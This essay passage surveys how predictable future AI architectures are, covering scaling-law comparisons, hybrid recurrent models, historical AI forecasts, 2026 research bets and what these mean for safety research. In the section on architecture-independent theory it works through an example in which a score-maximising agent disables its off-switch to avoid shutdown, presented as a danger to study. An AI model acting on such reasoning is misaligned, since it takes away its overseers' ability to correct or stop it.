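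Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) compared ten designs for language models in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*. They trained more than 100 models, each with between 15 million and 40 billion weights. One design, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated search. The table shows scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tests.

| Size | Ordinary transformer | Evolved Transformer |
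|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Small | 65.3 | 66.2 |
| Base | 74.0 | 70.5 |
| Large | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| XL | 81.5 | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer led by less than a point at the two smallest sizes, which could be chance, but it was clearly behind at most of the larger ones. ALBERT, which reuses the same weights in every layer, got worse as it grew, falling from 62.0 to 54.1. The ordinary transformer gained the most from extra compute, although it was not the best design at every size.

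Tay and colleagues also found that a design can predict text well but do poorly on tasks that require using it, which even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have revealed. Their smallest network with lightweight convolutions predicted text almost as well as the smallest transformer, but it scored 49.5 on questions about a given passage, while the transformer scored 73.6.

Rankings of methods can change with size because different things limit small and large projects. Xiao tested L2 regularisation, which reduces overfitting by penalising large weights. On ImageNet it raised a network's accuracy from 70.3% to 76.4%. In a language model with 151 million weights it hardly changed the loss (2.975 with, 2.980 without), because the model had far more text than it could memorise and was not overfitting. AlexNet was very prone to overfitting, so a researcher trained in 2012 would have learned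 to value methods that matter less when data is plentiful.

Researchers have become better at measuring slopes, though, which weakens the second step of the argument. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) trained transformers that gain layers partway through training. The factor of compute this saved grew with scale, whereas a change of architecture had usually been assumed to save the same factor at every scale. At 10²⁰ FLOP, an ordinary transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Chen and colleagues then trained a model with eight times the most compute they had used to fit their curves, and its loss matched their prediction. At that scale an ordinary transformer needed 1.8 times as much compute, and they project that it would need 2.7 times as much at 10²⁵ FLOP.

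Other researchers had been growing networks during training since at least 2015, but had tested the idea at only one or a few sizes, which may be why nobody noticed that it changes the slope. This is a modest example of a published idea whose value went unrecognised for a decade, though an affordable experiment was enough to reveal it.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such experiments standard. A researcher trains a new design at five budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, fits a curve to the losses and compares it with the curve of an established design. For two established designs, the curves predicted to within 0.5% the loss of runs up to about ten times larger. The simplest version takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is 300 times AlexNet's training compute, but one H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could complete it in about four days.

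Most new designs do not get a test like this. According to Wang and colleagues, university researchers often compare designs at a single small size, while companies rarely publish what they tried and abandoned. In their survey, academic work made up about a third of the papers on language model architecture but received less than a tenth of the citations. A better design could therefore already be published without anyone having measured its slope.

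The tests by Chen and colleagues also stop at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so they did not check the curve up to 10²⁵ FLOP, which is about 8,000 times more.

Another limit is that people keep changing the designs. In 2025, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of this research, advised caution about drastic changes to the transformer's core, because the ordinary version had scaled best. By November 2026, Wang and colleagues described hybrid designs as mainstream. A hybrid replaces many of the transformer's attention layers, which link tokens directly, with recurrent layers, which work more like an LSTM.

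*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) made this change in a model with seven billion weights, replacing three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens. Attention is good at recalling exact details from earlier text, while these recurrent layers are good at tracking something that changes step by step and, unlike an LSTM, can process many tokens at once during training. Recurrence had lost to the transformer after 2017, but it came back in a new form as part of the transformer, which nobody could have predicted from the slope of an LSTM's scaling curve.

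### What has lasted since 1989

When Karpathy rebuilt LeCun's zip-code network in 2022, he was struck by how little had changed. He noted that researchers still stacked layers of units and trained them with backpropagation, only on a far larger scale. If the next 33 years go the same way, he wrote, the networks of 2055 will be basically the same as those of 2022, except that the models and datasets will be about ten million times larger.

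Whether this refutes the argument depends on how much detail one wants to foresee. Someone who predicted in 1989 that the best AI of 2026 would consist of layered networks trained by backpropagation would have been right. That prediction is useful because it rules out expert systems and support vector machines. But they would have had no reason to predict attention layers, and might well have expected squashing functions to remain in use.

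Karpathy's comparison also has a selection bias, because he chose LeCun's network for the success of its descendants. Someone in 1989 choosing a prominent AI system that they expected to last would probably have chosen an expert system. The comparison shows that the successful design was stable once people had found it, but not that they could have recognised it in advance.

The prediction that future systems will resemble current ones is safer today than it was in 1989, when neural networks were one approach among several. Chips and software are now designed for neural networks, which also receive nearly all of the funding, and a rival has to beat a design that thousands of people have spent years refining. On Hooker's account of the hardware lottery, these advantages would favour relatives of the transformer even if something better existed.

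### The record of forecasts

A forecast can identify the right design but misjudge when it will succeed. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network. The New York Times described it as the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk, see and write. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, recounts that hand-written rules had displaced his approach by the time he died in 1971. Rosenblatt had backed the right family of designs, but neural networks took another four decades to prevail.

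Herbert Simon, another AI pioneer, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 40, but early researchers made a more serious mistake about design. They believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have found the core of human intelligence, according to a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. Deep Blue won mainly by fast search, and researchers learned little from it about how to recognise a photograph or write a sentence.

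In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% of those who answered said computers would reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. In 1977 McCarthy estimated between five and 500 years, a range so wide that he came close to admitting that nobody could foresee the answer. He thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs, and compared the task to a mixture of Einsteins and the Manhattan Project in which "you want the Einsteins first".

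Muehlhauser warns that later writers often exaggerate the confidence of these early forecasts. A 1970 Life magazine article quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

Moravec's 1998 forecast has held up better. Gwern counts him and Schmidhuber among the few people whose expectations roughly came true. But Moravec was right about when cheap machines would speed up AI progress, and he could predict that without knowing what programs they would run.

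For Go, most experts were too pessimistic. Contributors to a 2012 book on reinforcement learning wrote that such methods could hardly be used well for Go because an accurate value function was so hard to learn. They thought a method that could learn one for complex games and still evaluate positions quickly would be very interesting. DeepMind developed one within four years. The contributors had correctly described what was missing, but their examples were linear functions for chess, while the solution was a deep convolutional network. It can therefore be much easier to foresee what a design must do than to foresee the design itself.

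Correct forecasts are also easy to find afterwards. If twenty researchers each back a different design and one design wins, its backer will look far-sighted even if all twenty were guessing. Gwern cannot remember any graph of neural networks' performance that should have convinced a neutral observer in the 1990s. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, and people interviewed by Alexander Kruel.

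An observer in 2026 has many graphs, but most track transformers. These graphs are therefore better evidence that transformers will keep improving than that no other design could overtake them.

### The bets of 2026

Transformers are still getting better with scale, and the newsletter Transformer reports little hard evidence that they will stop soon. But several leading researchers expect that something else will be needed. Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers".

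LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to work on a different design, his Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Language models predict the next token, and many image generators reconstruct individual pixels, while JEPA predicts a compressed description. Shown a video of a tree in the wind, it could predict that the branches will sway without predicting where each leaf will be. An agent could use such a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one. A robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, moved unfamiliar objects on command, but so far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

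People who share LeCun's doubts often point to how little experience humans need to learn a skill. A learner in Florida can get a driving licence after 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the learner has also spent at least 15 years seeing and moving, with a brain shaped by evolution. Still, it suggests much more efficient learning is possible.

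Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. They call this the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

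A network that keeps learning tends to lose what it learned earlier. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting a few little-used units. Oak Lab is aiming for a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, which is about what a human brain uses and a thirty-fifth of what one H100 GPU can draw.

These experts disagree about much, but they all expect future systems to use neural networks that learn from data or experience. Their main ideas are already in print, and temporal-difference learning, which Sutton still relies on, dates from the 1980s. If one of them is right, the future design will have been published but not widely recognised, whereas if Byrnes is right, none of them has described it. Most of these experts have money or reputation at stake, as do the companies scaling up transformers, so their confidence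 is weak evidence either way.

### Safety work on systems like today's

Safety researchers have to choose what to study before they know what the first AGI will look like. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, argued for studying systems like those that already existed. He used the term "prosaic" for an AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence, and put the probability of one at more than 10%. He thought prosaic AGI, if it came, would probably come soon and leave less time to prepare, so work on this case would matter most. He also expected any other kind of AGI to share many techniques with existing systems.

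Christiano argued against waiting until the design is known. Suppose each possible design needs completely different safety work, and the most likely design has a probability of 25%. Researchers who prepare for that design have a 25% chance of doing useful work. If they knew the design in advance, their work would always be useful, which would make them at most four times as effective. In general the factor is 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely design.

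The smaller p is, the weaker this answer becomes. If p were 1%, knowing the design would make the work up to 100 times as effective, so waiting would be far more attractive. Christiano expected p to be fairly high because there are not many large-scale choices of architecture. He guessed that someone asked in 1990 how an AGI might work could easily have assigned a 10% to 20% probability to the designs he had in mind in 2016. He made that guess with hindsight, but the success of language models since then has made prosaic AGI look more likely.

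Christiano was partly wrong about the design, because he expected a prosaic AGI to learn mainly by reinforcement learning, whereas language models first learn from text. But his work on human feedback shows that a safety method can outlast the architecture it was first tested on. In 2017 he and his colleagues used people's judgements to train programs that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and developers later applied the same approach to transformers.

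An essay on the website Reducing Suffering reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. It predicts several surprises that nobody can foresee, but still assumes for planning purposes that present trends will continue, because without a strong reason to expect a particular surprise, there is nothing more specific to plan for.

The main objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, MIRI thinks Christiano's proposals only obscure the core difficulties of making AI safe, while he is not convinced that there is a deep core difficulty. Some of his proposals use many layers of AI systems to help supervise more capable ones. Yudkowsky doubts that such a complicated setup would work on the first try. Christiano replies that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution,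 and that if this one has none, people need to find out early so they can agree not to build such systems.

### Theory that assumes no architecture

In its research agendas, MIRI tried to avoid guessing the design of future systems by studying idealised agents. Its researchers asked, for example, how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, or how to build an agent that lets people correct it.

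A calculation shows why such work might apply to any architecture. Suppose an agent expects to score 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if its operators switch it off, and there is a 20% chance that they will. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. If it loses 1 point by disabling the switch, it can expect 9. An agent that simply maximises its expected score will disable the switch. The calculation is the same whether the agent is a transformer, a JEPA or something not yet invented.

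The calculation assumes that the agent maximises a fixed score, and critics object to this assumption. Nobody writes a goal into a language model. Training adjusts billions of weights, and the resulting model may behave like a maximiser in some situations but not in others. A theorem about ideal agents can reveal a danger, but it doesn't show an engineer which weights to change. *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?*, a forum post, makes the objection most bluntly, saying that most approaches to making AGI safe, including MIRI's, are not relevant to prosaic AGI.

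Byrnes takes a third approach and prepares for one specific design that does not exist yet, an AI that learns as the brain does. He thinks such a system could go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability in two years or less, with perhaps 30 person-years of research or fewer. If so, researchers would have little time to experiment on it and would have to do most of the safety work beforehand. They can start now because brains are available to study. Since this approach relies on a single design, Christiano's formula applies to it as well, and the work will be useful only if Byrnes has picked the right one.

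A change in architecture would affect some safety methods much more than others. Researchers can test how a model behaves without knowing anything about its layers. But tools that trace which earlier tokens a model attends to would miss three quarters of the token-mixing layers in Olmo Hybrid, because those layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens instead of attending to them.
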